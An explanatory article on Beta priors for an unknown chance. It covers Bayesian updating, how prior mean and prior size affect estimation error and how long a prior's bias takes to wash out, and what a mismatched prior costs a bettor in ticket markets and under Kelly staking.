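# Beta priors on an unknown chance: how much the choice matters, and whether indifference justifies a flat prior

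## What is a Beta prior?

A Beta prior is a probability distribution that expresses a person's opinion about an unknown chance before the data come in. The chance might be that a coin lands heads or that a patient responds to a drug. Two positive numbers, a and b, determine the distribution, which statisticians write as Beta(a,b). They like Beta priors mainly because updating one takes only counting. Each success adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b. Philosophers have also used Beta priors as a simple model of learning from experience. In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) trace that use through works by W. E. Johnson, Bruno de Finetti and Rudolf Carnap published between 1924 and 1952.

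### Chance and credence

The word "probability" can mean two different things here. The *chance* of heads, p, is a property of the coin and the way someone tosses it. It is the same on every toss, and usually nobody knows it. A *credence*, q, is a person's degree of belief that the next toss will land heads. Someone with a credence of 0.6 regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. Two people can have different credences about the same coin, but their credences don't affect its chance of heads.

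Chance also differs from observed frequency. A fair coin has a chance of about 0.117 of landing heads exactly seven times in ten tosses, so seven heads in ten is unremarkable even when p is 0.5. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out more generally, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), that a coin whose chance of heads is neither 0 nor 1 has some chance of producing any frequency of heads.

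Lewis also proposed a rule connecting chance to credence, which he called the Principal Principle. Someone who is sure of the chance, and has no inside information about the outcome, such as a report from a witness who saw the coin land, should have a credence equal to the chance. Someone unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, weighting each by their credence in it. In Lewis's example, a person has credence 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Their credence in heads should then be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80, or 62%. The calculation is the same for a Beta prior, except that the prior spreads belief over every chance from 0 to 1 instead of over three.

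The arithmetic below assumes *binomial* trials. The number of trials is fixed, each has two possible outcomes, the chance of success, p, is the same every time, and, given p, the trials are independent. Coin tosses fit well. A basketball player's free throws may not, if the player tires or improves. Earlier results change the prediction for the next trial only through what they indicate about p. For someone who does not know p, a head is evidence that p is high, and so a reason to expect another head.

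### The density and its update

Beta(a,b) assigns to each possible chance p the density

f(p) = [Γ(a+b) / (Γ(a) Γ(b))] × p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1)

as in the textbook chapter Bayes Rules!'s *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*. The height of this curve shows how plausible one chance is relative to another, and the area under it between two chances is the probability that p lies between them. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial beyond whole numbers; for a whole number z, Γ(z) is (z−1)!. The fraction at the front does not contain p. It only scales the curve so that the total area is 1.

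Now suppose that n tosses produce h heads and t tails. By Bayes' rule, the new density is proportional to the old density multiplied by the likelihood, which is the probability of those data on the supposition that the chance is p. Any particular sequence with h heads and t tails has probability p^h × (1−p)^t. Many sequences have the same counts, but their number does not depend on p and drops out. The multiplication is then

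p^(a−1) (1−p)^(b−1) × p^h (1−p)^t = p^(a+h−1) (1−p)^(b+t−1)

The exponents add, so the right-hand side has the form of another Beta density. Since the area must again be 1, it must be Beta(a+h, b+t). Statisticians call a prior *conjugate* when updating keeps it within its own family. Because the result depends only on the prior and the counts h and t, the order of the tosses is irrelevant, and updating after every toss gives the same result as updating once on the full record.

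Wagenmakers and Matzke (2024), in *Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up*, follow the curve through two trials. It begins as Beta(1,1), a flat line. After a success it becomes Beta(2,1), a rising straight line with a mean of 2/3. After a failure it becomes Beta(2,2), a dome. The mean is back at 1/2, but the person now gives more credibility to chances near 1/2 and less to those near 0 or 1 than at the start.

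### Prior mean and prior size

The credence in success on the next trial is the average of all possible chances, weighted by the density. That average is the mean of the distribution. Multiplying the Beta density by p raises the first exponent by one, so the integral reduces to a ratio of gamma functions, and the identity Γ(z+1) = z Γ(z) simplifies the ratio to a/(a+b). Before any data, then, the credence is the *prior mean*, m = a/(a+b). After h successes in n trials it is

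q = (a+h) / (a+b+n)

The sum s = a+b is the *prior size*. With it the formula splits into two parts, as Cook (2026), in *Posterior mean*, and Kalina (2025), in *Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis*, both show:

q = [s/(s+n)] × m + [n/(s+n)] × (h/n)

The new credence is a weighted average of the prior mean, with weight s, and the observed frequency, with weight n. When n equals s, the credence is halfway between the two.

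An election example in Bayes Rules! shows how someone might choose the two numbers from past records. A candidate's support averaged about 45% across thirty earlier polls, and Beta(45,55) matches both that average and the spread of the polls. Its mean is 0.45 and its size is 100. In a new poll, 30 of 50 voters support the candidate, a frequency of 0.60. The updated distribution is Beta(75,75), with a mean of 0.50. The prior mean gets two thirds of the weight in this new mean because the prior contributes 100 of the total size of 150.

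The parameters a and b are naturally read as imaginary successes and failures. Kalina describes the estimate as the observed frequency that would result from a+b additional experiments, a of them successful. Wagenmakers and Matzke mention a continuing dispute over whether the imaginary counts should be a and b or one less than each. The answer depends on where the counting starts. If it starts from Beta(1,1), the smaller counts fit, because seeing nine heads and nine tails turns Beta(1,1) into Beta(10,10). But the weights in the formula for q are a and b themselves, so the full counts are the useful ones for credences and bets.

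### Seven heads in ten tosses

Five priors show the range of the family. Beta(1,1), the *flat* or *uniform* prior, has the same density at every chance. Beta(1/2,1/2), the Jeffreys prior, is U-shaped, with its lowest point at 0.5 and steep rises towards 0 and 1, so a strong bias towards heads or tails is more likely than not. Beta(10,10) has a hump around 0.5 and puts little probability below 0.2 or above 0.8. Beta(100,100) has a narrow spike at 0.5. Beta(100,1) puts nearly all its probability close to 1, with less than one in 30,000 on a chance of heads below 0.9.

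Suppose that five people hold these priors about one coin, and that all of them watch it land heads seven times in ten.

| Prior | Credence in heads before | Prior size | Weight on the data | Distribution after | Credence in heads after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.500 | 2 | 0.833 | Beta(8,4) | 0.667 |
| Beta(1/2,1/2) | 0.500 | 1 | 0.909 | Beta(7.5,3.5) | 0.682 |
| Beta(10,10) | 0.500 | 20 | 0.333 | Beta(17,13) | 0.567 |
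| Beta(100,1) | 0.990 | 101 | 0.090 | Beta(107,4) | 0.964 |
| Beta(100,100) | 0.500 | 200 | 0.048 | Beta(107,103) | 0.510 |

The people with the flat and Jeffreys priors end up close to the observed frequency of 0.7, and to each other, because both priors carry little weight compared with ten tosses, even though they look quite different. The person with the Beta(10,10) prior moves a third of the way from 0.5 to 0.7.

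Before the tosses, someone with a Beta(100,1) prior would have put the probability of exactly seven heads in ten at about one in 1,900. That result should surprise them, yet their credence falls only from 0.990 to 0.964. Updating within the Beta family only adds the seven heads and three tails to the prior's counts. It has no step for recognizing that the prior was poor and discarding it.

### Equal belief is not openness

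Four of the five people start with the same credence, 0.5, and would pay the same price for a ticket on the first toss, but they are not equally ready to learn. A single head raises the credence by (1−m)/(s+1), which takes the holder of Beta(1,1) from 0.5 to 0.667 and the holder of Beta(100,100) from 0.5 to about 0.502. For a symmetric prior, the number of consecutive heads needed to raise the credence to 0.75 equals the prior size, so it takes 2 heads for Beta(1,1), 20 for Beta(10,10), and 200 for Beta(100,100).

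Lewis describes the extreme case of a person who remains certain that a coin is fair after seeing 86 heads in 100 tosses. That person's credence in heads should still be 0.5, however unreasonable the certainty. A symmetric Beta prior approaches this state as a and b grow without limit. After the same tosses, the flat prior would give a credence of 0.853, and Beta(100,100) would give 0.62.

Babic and colleagues distinguish an opinion's *valence*, which is the way it points and how strongly, from its *resilience*, which is the weight of evidence behind it. For a Beta distribution, they measure resilience by a+b. In their example, Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses and Beatrice has seen 3 in 10. Both estimate the probability of heads on the next toss at 0.3, but a few more tosses should change Beatrice's estimate much more than Ahmed's.

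The difference is visible even before new data arrive. Babic and colleagues compare Beta(2,2) with Beta(100,100). Someone with a Beta(2,2) prior is 95% sure that the chance lies between about 0.1 and 0.9, while someone with a Beta(100,100) prior is 95% sure that it lies between 0.43 and 0.57. The difference also affects bets on more than one toss. The credence that the next two tosses will both be heads is m × (a+1)/(s+1), since the first head would raise the credence in the second. This is 1/3 under Beta(1,1) and just over 1/4 under Beta(100,100). Two people who agree about one toss can therefore disagree about a pair, and either could offer the other a bet on the pair that both would accept.

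Uncertainty about the chance also widens forecasts of many future cases. Wagenmakers and Matzke use a Dutch survey, in which 24 of 121 older people reported being bullied, to predict the number among 100 nursing-home residents. If the true proportion were known to be 0.20, the number would have a 95% probability of falling between 13 and 28. When they start from a flat prior and account for the uncertainty that remains after 121 answers, the range widens to between 11 and 32.

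A large prior can be reasonable. Someone who has tossed similar coins thousands of times has good reason to hold Beta(100,100) about a new one, and would be foolish to give it up after seven heads in ten tosses. Choosing a prior is harder without such a record. Under the *principle of indifference*, possibilities should get equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. Applied to heads and tails, the principle requires a credence of 0.5 in each, which every symmetric Beta prior supplies. It yields Beta(1,1) only when applied to the possible chances themselves, so that intervals of equal length between 0 and 1 get equal probability.

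With that prior, the credence in another success after h successes in n trials is (h+1)/(n+2). This is the *rule of succession*, which Pierre-Simon Laplace made famous. It gives the figure of 8/12 for seven heads in ten tosses.

Anyone who has to estimate or bet on an unknown chance faces two questions. How much do a and b affect early estimates and bets when the prior mean is near the true chance, and when it is far from it? And does the principle of indifference, or caution, make Beta(1,1) the right starting point for someone with no good reason to lean either way?

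## How much does a wrong prior distort an estimate?

Suppose someone with a Beta(a,b) prior tosses a coin n times and arrives at the credence q = (a+h)/(n+s). How far q lies from the true chance p depends partly on luck, since the same coin can produce many different records. To separate the effect of the prior from the luck, statisticians hold p fixed and average the *squared error* (q−p)² over every possible record, weighting each record by its probability. This average is the *mean squared error*.

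In n tosses the number of heads has mean np and variance np(1−p). The average credence is therefore (sm+np)/(n+s), which misses p by

bias = s(m−p)/(n+s)

The credence also varies around this average from one record to another, with variance np(1−p)/(n+s)². The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias:

mean squared error = [n·p(1−p) + s²(m−p)²] / (n+s)²

The term with p(1−p) is noise from the tosses, and the term with (m−p)² is bias from the prior. A larger prior size reduces the noise, because each toss moves the credence less, but it also increases the bias unless m equals p.

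A matched prior adds no bias, so making it larger can only reduce the error. The next table compares the flat prior with Beta(100,1), whose mean is 0.99, and with a matched prior of size 100, which is Beta(10,90), Beta(50,50) or Beta(90,10) depending on the chance. The figures are root mean squared errors, so they are on the same scale as the chance.

| True chance | Tosses | Flat prior | Matched prior, size 100 | Beta(100,1) |
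|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.149 | 0.006 | 0.848 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.103 | 0.009 | 0.810 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.044 | 0.014 | 0.596 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.150 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.160 | 0.011 | 0.467 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.132 | 0.014 | 0.446 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.329 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.084 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.149 | 0.006 | 0.086 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.103 | 0.009 | 0.082 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.044 | 0.014 | 0.062 |
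| 0.9 | 500 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.019 |

The error under the matched prior grows at first, because the credence is exactly right before any tosses and early data can only pull it away from the truth. The error peaks when n equals s and then declines. Someone uncertain about a coin cannot count on having such a prior, so its column is best read as a limit on what prior knowledge could achieve.

When the true chance is 0.9, the mean of Beta(100,1) is too high by 0.09, but this prior still gives better estimates than the flat prior for the first 16 tosses. Over those tosses, its bias causes less error than the random variation in the flat prior's estimates. From the 17th toss onwards, the flat prior does better.

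### When an informed prior wins

An informed prior has a smaller mean squared error than the flat prior when

[n·p(1−p) + s²(m−p)²] / (n+s)² < [n·p(1−p) + (1−2p)²] / (n+2)²

A larger prior needs a mean m closer to the true chance p to give a smaller expected squared error than a flat prior. The allowed gap also shrinks as tosses accumulate, although by then the choice of prior makes much less difference to the estimate. If p is 0.5, m must be within 0.18 of p after ten tosses for a prior of size 20, and within 0.14 for a prior of size 100. After 500 tosses, these limits fall to 0.15 and 0.07.

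The comparison with the observed frequency h/n has a simpler answer. Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, review a general result that Samaniego and Reneau published in 1994. For a coin, it implies that the prior improves on the observed frequency exactly when

(m−p)² < p(1−p) × (2/s + 1/n)

Unless p is 0 or 1, a small enough prior size satisfies this condition, however poor the prior mean. Neath and Langenfeld conclude that a prior does harm only when its holder is both "misguided" and "stubborn", meaning that the holder makes a poor guess and gives it too much weight.

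*Baseball and Bayes* (Hardin, 2022) gives an example that illustrates both conditions. A scout wants to estimate an amateur's chance of getting a hit against a major-league pitcher from ten attempts. Scouts doubt that the amateur is good enough to be a professional, so Hardin considers priors with low means, including Beta(3,17), with mean 0.15, and Beta(9,162), with mean 0.05. Suppose the scouts are badly wrong and his true chance is 0.30, the average of a very good major-league batter. The typical error (root mean squared error) is then 0.145 for the observed frequency, 0.111 for Beta(3,17) and 0.234 for Beta(9,162). Beta(3,17) still helps, although its mean is half the true value. If the true chance is 0.15, even Beta(9,162) has a smaller typical error than the observed frequency, 0.092 compared with 0.113.

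*Bayesian estimation with informative priors is indistinguishable from data falsification* argues that an informed prior mixes invented data with real observations, whereas an analysis with a uniform prior rests only on what the researcher observed. An informed prior does act like added data, but so does the flat prior, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After ten tosses, these additions reduce the error whenever the true chance lies between about 0.14 and 0.86. Imaginary trials can therefore bring an estimate closer to the truth, which falsified data would do only by accident. The objection is stronger as an argument for requiring people to disclose their priors.

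For a given prior mean, the prior size that minimizes the error is

s = p(1−p)/(m−p)²

By this formula, the best size does not depend on the number of tosses. Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), derives the same result for a family of methods studied by Carnap, which for two outcomes amounts to the symmetric Beta priors. For a prior with a mean of 0.5, the best size is 24 if the true chance is 0.4, and about 0.6 if it is 0.1. The flat prior's size of 2 is best for chances near 0.21 and 0.79. Only someone who already knew p could use the formula to choose a prior.

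### How long the bias lasts

Setting the bias equal to a tolerance e and solving for n gives the number of trials needed to bring it down to that level:

n = s(|m−p|/e − 1)

If the prior is Beta(100,1), the true chance p is 0.1 and the tolerance is 0.05, the prior mean m differs from p by about 0.89. The number of tosses needed, n, is then 101 × (0.89/0.05 − 1), or about 1,700. With a flat prior, 14 tosses are enough. If the true chance is 0.9 instead, 81 are enough with Beta(100,1).

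For a fixed prior mean, the recovery time is proportional to the prior size. It also rises as the tolerance shrinks, from 1,700 tosses at e = 0.05 to about 8,900 at e = 0.01. The formula describes the average over possible records, so an unlucky run of tosses can keep one person's credence outside the tolerance for longer.

Bias eventually matters less than noise, because it shrinks in proportion to 1/n while the noise, measured as a standard deviation, shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The two are equal when n = s²(m−p)²/[p(1−p)], where p is the true chance, m is the prior mean and s is the sum of the prior's two parameters. With a true chance of 0.1, they are equal after about 7 tosses for the flat prior and about 90,000 for Beta(100,1). Most of the error under Beta(100,1) comes from the prior until that point.

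### What washing out guarantees

*Washing out* is the fading of a prior's influence as data accumulate. For Beta priors, it follows from the formula for q. The credence differs from the observed frequency by s|m − h/n|/(n+s), which is at most s/(n+s). This bound approaches zero as n grows, so the credences of two people who start with different Beta priors and see the same tosses converge, whatever the tosses are.

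Diaconis and Freedman (1990), in *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities*, prove a much more general result for a die with any finite number of sides and a group of people whose priors need not be Beta distributions. If these people all give every reasonable region of possible chances at least some common minimum probability, their updated opinions all concentrate near the observed proportions, at a rate that holds for the whole group. The result holds for every possible sequence of throws, including improbable ones.

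People with different priors may agree that p is near the observed frequency, but they are right only if the observed frequency is in fact close to p. The law of large numbers makes that very probable in a long series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enumerative Inductions* treats these two steps separately and puts numbers on the first. In its example, 248 of 400 randomly chosen voters, or 62%, prefer one candidate. How sure people must then be that the true share lies between 57% and 67% depends on K, a limit on how many times denser a person's prior may be outside that range than inside it.

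If K is 1, everyone must give the range a probability of at least 0.96. If K is 100, this guaranteed minimum falls to 0.20, but it rises above 0.99 with 1,600 voters and the same split. With 3,200 voters, it is 0.94 even if K is ten million. These results are reassuring for moderately opinionated people. For Beta(100,1), however, K would have to be about 10²⁴ in this example, so a simple-looking prior can be far more extreme than the cases in the encyclopedia's tables.

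No amount of data can correct a prior that excludes the true chance. Someone who is certain that a coin favours heads might spread their belief evenly over chances of heads from 0.5 to 1. If the true chance is 0.1, their belief will concentrate just above 0.5 and stay there, because a prior density of zero stays at zero whatever the likelihood. No Beta prior with finite, positive a and b excludes a region of chances in this way, but one with very large a and b can have nearly the same effect in practice. With Beta(1000000,1000000) and a true chance of 0.1, it takes 14 million tosses to reduce the bias to 0.05.

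A subtler exception arises when the true chance is exactly 0 or 1. In *Another Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition*, Wagenmakers and Bartoš imagine three friends predicting whether each of Harriet's pancakes will be vegan. Alex holds a Beta(300,3) prior, Bart holds Beta(100,3) and Cedric holds Beta(3,2). Every pancake turns out to be vegan. Alex predicts best at first, but Cedric eventually has the best record of the three, and his advantage grows without limit.

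This is because successes increase only a. After n of them, Alex's credence in a non-vegan pancake is 3/(303+n) and Cedric's is 2/(5+n). Cedric's is smaller from the 592nd success onwards, and the ratio of Alex's to Cedric's approaches 3 to 2. All three credences in a vegan pancake still approach 1, so the priors' effect on the estimates disappears. Cedric's better predictions take about 2.3 million pancakes to make up for his poor start against Alex. Wagenmakers and Bartoš add that for chances strictly between 0 and 1, the relative advantage settles at a fixed level that depends on the density each prior had at the true chance.

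Estimates are also less certain to converge on the truth in problems more complex than coin tossing. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) gives fairly natural cases in which Bayesian estimates of an unknown location fail to converge when the shape of the distribution is also unknown. Some of these cases involve the Dirichlet prior, a generalization of the Beta.

Such failures do not contradict an older theorem by Joseph Doob, which guarantees convergence only for "almost all" values of the unknown quantity, as measured by the prior itself. Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, regards this as completely satisfactory if nature draws the quantity at random from a known distribution. But if the quantity is fixed and the prior is only a convenient device, one needs to know which values are the exceptions.

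### Every prior is best on its own assumptions

Suppose a mint produces coins whose chances of heads follow a Beta(a,b) distribution, and someone draws one and tosses it n times. No estimate of the coin's chance of heads has a smaller average squared error than the mean of Beta(a,b) after updating on the tosses. Given the tosses, the expected squared error of any estimate is the variance of the updated distribution plus the squared distance between the estimate and that distribution's mean. Choosing the mean makes the distance zero. The average squared error, over both coins and tosses, is then s·m(1−m)/[(s+1)(n+s)], where s = a+b and m = a/(a+b).

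If all chances are equally common at the mint, the typical error after ten tosses is 0.118 with the flat prior and 0.518 with Beta(100,1). If the chances instead follow Beta(100,1), the typical error is 0.086 with the flat prior and 0.009 with Beta(100,1). A prior's spread matters as well as its mean. When all chances are equally common, Beta(100,100) has the right mean, but its typical error is 0.275 because it keeps every estimate close to 1/2.

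*Comparing Bayesian and frequentist estimates* simulates the favourable case, in which the analyst knows the true prior. It draws 10,000 chances evenly from 0 to 1, generates between 10 and 1,000 tosses for each, and uses a flat prior to compute ranges that should contain the true chance 95% of the time. The ranges miss at the expected 5% rate at every sample size. The paper acknowledges this assumption and notes that errors become more frequent as the analyst's prior departs from the true one, especially when data are few.

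So the fact that a prior is optimal on its own assumptions is no reason to prefer it to another. Lewis calls a method *immodest* if someone who relies on it would estimate that it is at least as accurate as its rivals. He argues that nobody could go on trusting a method that lacked this property, but that unreliable methods can have it too. For example, a crystal-gazer can look into the ball and see that crystal-gazing is reliable. Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, recommends checking how Bayesian estimates perform at particular plausible values of the unknown quantity, and under distributions other than the assumed prior. The table above is a check of the first kind.

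### Measuring a prior's influence

In practice p is unknown, so an analyst can't compute the actual error but can compare the conclusions that different priors yield from the same data. Casadei (2009), in *Estimating the selection efficiency*, advises physicists to do this routinely and to treat a visible difference as a sign that the sample is still too small to outweigh the prior. He finds little difference between the flat and Jeffreys priors except in very small samples. The credences these two priors yield differ by at most 0.038 after ten tosses and 0.005 after a hundred.

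In *Distances between nested densities and a measure of the impact*, Ley, Reinert and Swan (2015) compare whole distributions instead of single credences. They use the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They give lower and upper bounds on the distance between the updated distributions under a chosen prior and under the flat prior. The lower bound is the difference between the means of the two updated distributions.

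After seven heads in ten tosses, the upper and lower bounds for Beta(100,1) coincide, so the distance is 0.297. For the Jeffreys prior, the distance is between 0.015 and 0.026. For Beta(10,10), the general Beta formula gives a range of 0.10 to 0.75, which is too wide to be of much use. The formulas are more informative about how quickly the prior's influence fades. The distance generally shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and for the Jeffreys prior it can shrink faster if heads and tails are nearly balanced.

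*A general measure of the impact of priors in Bayesian statistics* (Ghaderinezhad and Ley, 2018) extends the bounds to comparisons between any two priors, so neither has to be flat. The bounds are still hard to calculate for complicated models, and *The Wasserstein Impact Measure (WIM)* (2020) offers a more practical measure based on the same distance.

A large distance shows that a prior has changed the answer, but not whether it has made the answer better. Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014), in *Being an informed Bayesian*, try to measure this with a *prior sample size*, the number of extra observations someone with a neutral baseline prior would need to match the accuracy of someone with the informed prior. Their measure of inaccuracy combines the variance of the updated distribution with the squared distance of its mean from the truth. When the prior conflicts with the data, the prior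 sample size can be negative, which means that using the prior is in effect equivalent to losing observations.

In their main example, Reimherr and colleagues estimate a mean whose true value is 1 from a series of measurements, using a prior that nominally counts for four measurements. If the prior mean is 1.5, the prior is in fact worth about four. If it is 3, the prior cancels about nine out of twenty real measurements. If it is exactly 1, the prior is worth about six. They call this last prior "super-informative" because it is centered on the true mean, whereas a real earlier study with four measurements would usually have missed it by some amount.

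The method has two limitations. The analyst doesn't know the true value and must substitute an estimate based on the baseline prior, so the method doesn't detect any conflict between the baseline and the data. The result can also depend on which quantity the analyst estimates. In a simulation of waiting times, the same prior had the effect of adding about 13 observations when estimating the rate of events, but of losing about 5 when estimating the average wait.

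The table of errors above gives a rougher version of this comparison, based only on the error of the credence. When the true chance is 0.1, someone who starts from Beta(100,1) has a typical error of 0.150 after 500 tosses of the coin. Someone who starts from the flat prior has about the same error after five tosses.

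## What does a wrong prior cost a bettor?

A simple betting game turns the squared errors of the last section into money. Before each toss, someone posts a price t, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The bettor then buys or sells, at that price, a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads and nothing if tails. Kyburg and Teng (1999), in *Choosing Among Interpretations of Probability*, use this market to compare methods of handling uncertainty, but they also let players sit out a toss. Someone with a definite credence q has no reason to sit out, because buying looks profitable at any price below q and selling at any price above it.

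### Why the loss equals the squared error

If the chance of heads is p, a buyer gains p−t on average and a seller gains t−p. Someone who buys below q and sells above it therefore has an average profit per bet of

∫₀^q (p−t) dt + ∫_q^1 (t−p) dt = 2pq − q² + 1/2 − p

This is largest when q equals p, where it comes to (p² + (1−p)²)/2. Nobody can do better on average without inside information about the toss. Subtracting the first profit from the second leaves

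p² − 2pq + q² = (q−p)²

A wrong credence costs the bettor money only when the price t falls between the credence q and the true chance p. The bettor then takes the wrong side and loses |p−t| on average instead of gaining it, so the error costs 2|p−t|. Doubling the gap between q and p doubles both the range of such prices and the average cost over that range, so the total cost quadruples.

The best attainable profit is 0.25 per bet for a fair coin, 0.41 when the chance of heads is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.5 when the outcome is certain. A bettor who always uses a credence of 0.5 earns 0.25 per bet whatever the chance of heads. A bettor with a credence of 0.99 loses 0.38 per bet when the chance of heads is 0.1, because they pay up to 99 cents for tickets worth 10 cents.

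The match with squared error depends on the prices being uniform. If some prices come up more often, or for higher stakes, the loss is the sum of 2|p−t| over the prices t between q and p, weighted by frequency and stakes. Schervish (1989), in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, showed that averaging the losses from buy-or-decline decisions over possible prices always gives a *proper scoring rule*, and that nearly every such rule comes from some choice of weights. A proper scoring rule is a penalty for inaccuracy that a person expects to minimize by reporting their actual credence. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, restates this theorem for philosophers.

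Equal weights give the squared error. Weights proportional to 1/(t(1−t)), which are heaviest near 0 and 1, give the log loss. Levinstein argues that the right measure of inaccuracy therefore depends on the decisions a person expects to face. For a homeowner considering fire insurance, a credence of 0.01 in a fire is very different from 0.0001, so the log loss fits better than the squared error, at least until the credence is so small that no policy on offer would be worth buying. The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two forecasters, as an example in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) shows.

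### Adding up the losses

Now suppose that someone starts from a Beta(a,b) prior, bets on every toss and updates after each one. The expected loss on each bet is the mean squared error of the credence at that point. The bias contributes s²(m−p)²/(n+s)² to the bet that follows n tosses. Over an unlimited series of bets, the sum of 1/(n+s)² is slightly more than 1/s, so the bias costs about

s(m−p)²

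in total. This is what the bettor would lose by keeping the original error for s bets and then correcting it completely. In fact the error fades gradually, and about half of the total loss falls within the first s bets.

The table gives the expected total loss compared with a bettor who knows the chance. The flat and matched columns apply to a chance of either 0.1 or 0.9. The matched prior again has size 100.

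| Bets | Best attainable profit | Loss, flat prior | Loss, matched prior | Loss, Beta(100,1), chance 0.9 | Loss, Beta(100,1), chance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.1 | 0.44 | 0.0004 | 0.07 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 41 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 40.1 |
| 1,000 | 410 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 73.2 |

When the chance is 0.1, the eventual loss from the bias of Beta(100,1) is about 80. A bettor with this prior loses money on average on each of the first 40 bets and doesn't break even overall until the 96th. By then, a bettor with the flat prior has made almost 39.

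With a matched prior, the only loss comes from the noise in the tosses. After N bets, with N much larger than s, the noise has cost about p(1−p)(ln N − ln s − 1). Since the flat prior has size 2, its noise costs more by p(1−p)·ln(s/2). It also has a small bias of its own unless the coin is fair. Over a long series, the matched prior therefore saves about

p(1−p)·ln(s/2) + 0.64(1−2p)²

For a matched prior of size 100 and a chance of 0.9, the two terms are 0.35 and 0.41, which sum to 0.76. The matched prior therefore gains about 0.8 over the flat prior, while a badly mismatched prior of nearly the same size loses about 80.

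The gain is small because a bettor can't save more than they would have lost with the flat prior, and those losses soon become small. When the chance is 0.9, a bettor with the flat prior loses 0.16 on the first bet but only about 0.01 on the eleventh. A larger prior size s extends the saving to later bets, where there is less and less to save, so the gain grows only with the logarithm of s. The loss from a wrong mean grows in proportion to s, because a larger s keeps the bettor near the wrong credence for longer.

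Suppose a bettor knows that the chance is either 0.9 or 0.1 and must choose between Beta(90,10) and the flat prior for a long series of bets. Choosing Beta(90,10) over the flat prior gains the bettor 0.76 if the chance is 0.9 and loses about 64 if it is 0.1. Beta(90,10) therefore has the higher expected profit only if the bettor is at least 98.8% sure that the chance is 0.9.

A small mismatch does much less harm, because the loss depends on the square of the distance between the prior's mean and the true chance. When the chance is 0.9, a prior of size 100 beats the flat prior over any number of bets if its mean is within about 0.087 of the truth. For a prior of size 10, the limit is 0.23. Beta(100,1) misses by 0.09, just outside the limit for its size, and nearly ties with the flat prior. Its holder is ahead of the flat prior's holder by 0.38 after 17 bets, stays ahead until about the 960th,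 and never falls more than 0.06 behind. Someone who expects to make only a few dozen bets would do better with this slightly wrong prior than with the flat one.

Over 100 bets at a chance of 0.9, someone who knows the chance expects to make 41, with a standard deviation of about 4. The matched prior's advantage over the flat prior after the same number of bets is 0.65, which luck would usually hide in a single series of results, but a shortfall of 40 would be obvious.

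### Staking a share of wealth

In the ticket market the stakes are the same on every bet, so one bad bet doesn't reduce what the bettor can win later, as it does for someone who reinvests their winnings. In 1956 John Kelly proposed that a bettor who reinvests should maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. *Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs* (2026) describes this as the ideal strategy for someone who knows the distribution of payoffs. Over a long series of bets, this strategy almost certainly produces more wealth than staking any other fixed fraction.

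In the version that *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) describes, the bettor divides all of their wealth among the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they assign. Each result multiplies their wealth by the probability they gave it, divided by the probability implied by the odds. For a coin at even odds, a bettor who gives heads a probability of q puts a share q of their wealth on heads and 1−q on tails. Heads multiplies their wealth by 2q, and tails by 2(1−q).

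After n tosses, these factors multiply to 2ⁿ times the product of the credences the bettor gave to the outcomes that occurred. By the rules of conditional probability, that product of credences is the probability of the whole sequence under the prior. For a given n, final wealth is therefore proportional to that probability, and the logarithm of final wealth is a constant minus the bettor's total log loss.

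Suppose that a coin lands heads ten times in a row and that each bettor starts with one dollar.

| Prior | Probability of ten heads | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(100,1) | 10/11 | $931 |
| Beta(1,1) | 1/11 | $93 |
| Beta(1,100) | about 2 in 10¹⁴ | about $0.00000000002 |

The holder of Beta(100,1) ends with ten times as much as the holder of the flat prior. The holder of Beta(1,100) loses almost everything, though a Kelly bettor never reaches exactly zero. The advantage of Beta(100,1) over the flat prior can't exceed a factor of 100, however long the run of heads, but there is no comparable limit on how far a bettor can fall behind if their prior favors the wrong side.

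A bettor can be thought of as dividing their money among many agents, each of whom bets as if a particular chance were the true one. The prior density determines how much each agent receives. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) proves that a single bettor can reproduce the agents' combined wealth for any prior between 0 and 1. In the long run, agents close to the true chance hold nearly all of the money. The ratio of the bettor's wealth to that of someone with a flat prior therefore approaches the density that the bettor's prior gave to the true chance. Wagenmakers and Bartoš observed the same thing about predictions of pancakes.

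Beta(90,10) has a density of about 13 at 0.9, so if the true chance is 0.9, a bettor with this prior ends up about 13 times as rich as one with the flat prior. Beta(100,1) has density 100p⁹⁹. If the true chance is 0.1, a bettor with this prior ends up with 10⁻⁹⁷ times the flat prior bettor's wealth. If the true chance is 0.9, the same small mismatch that cost almost nothing in the ticket market leaves the bettor with 0.003 times that wealth.

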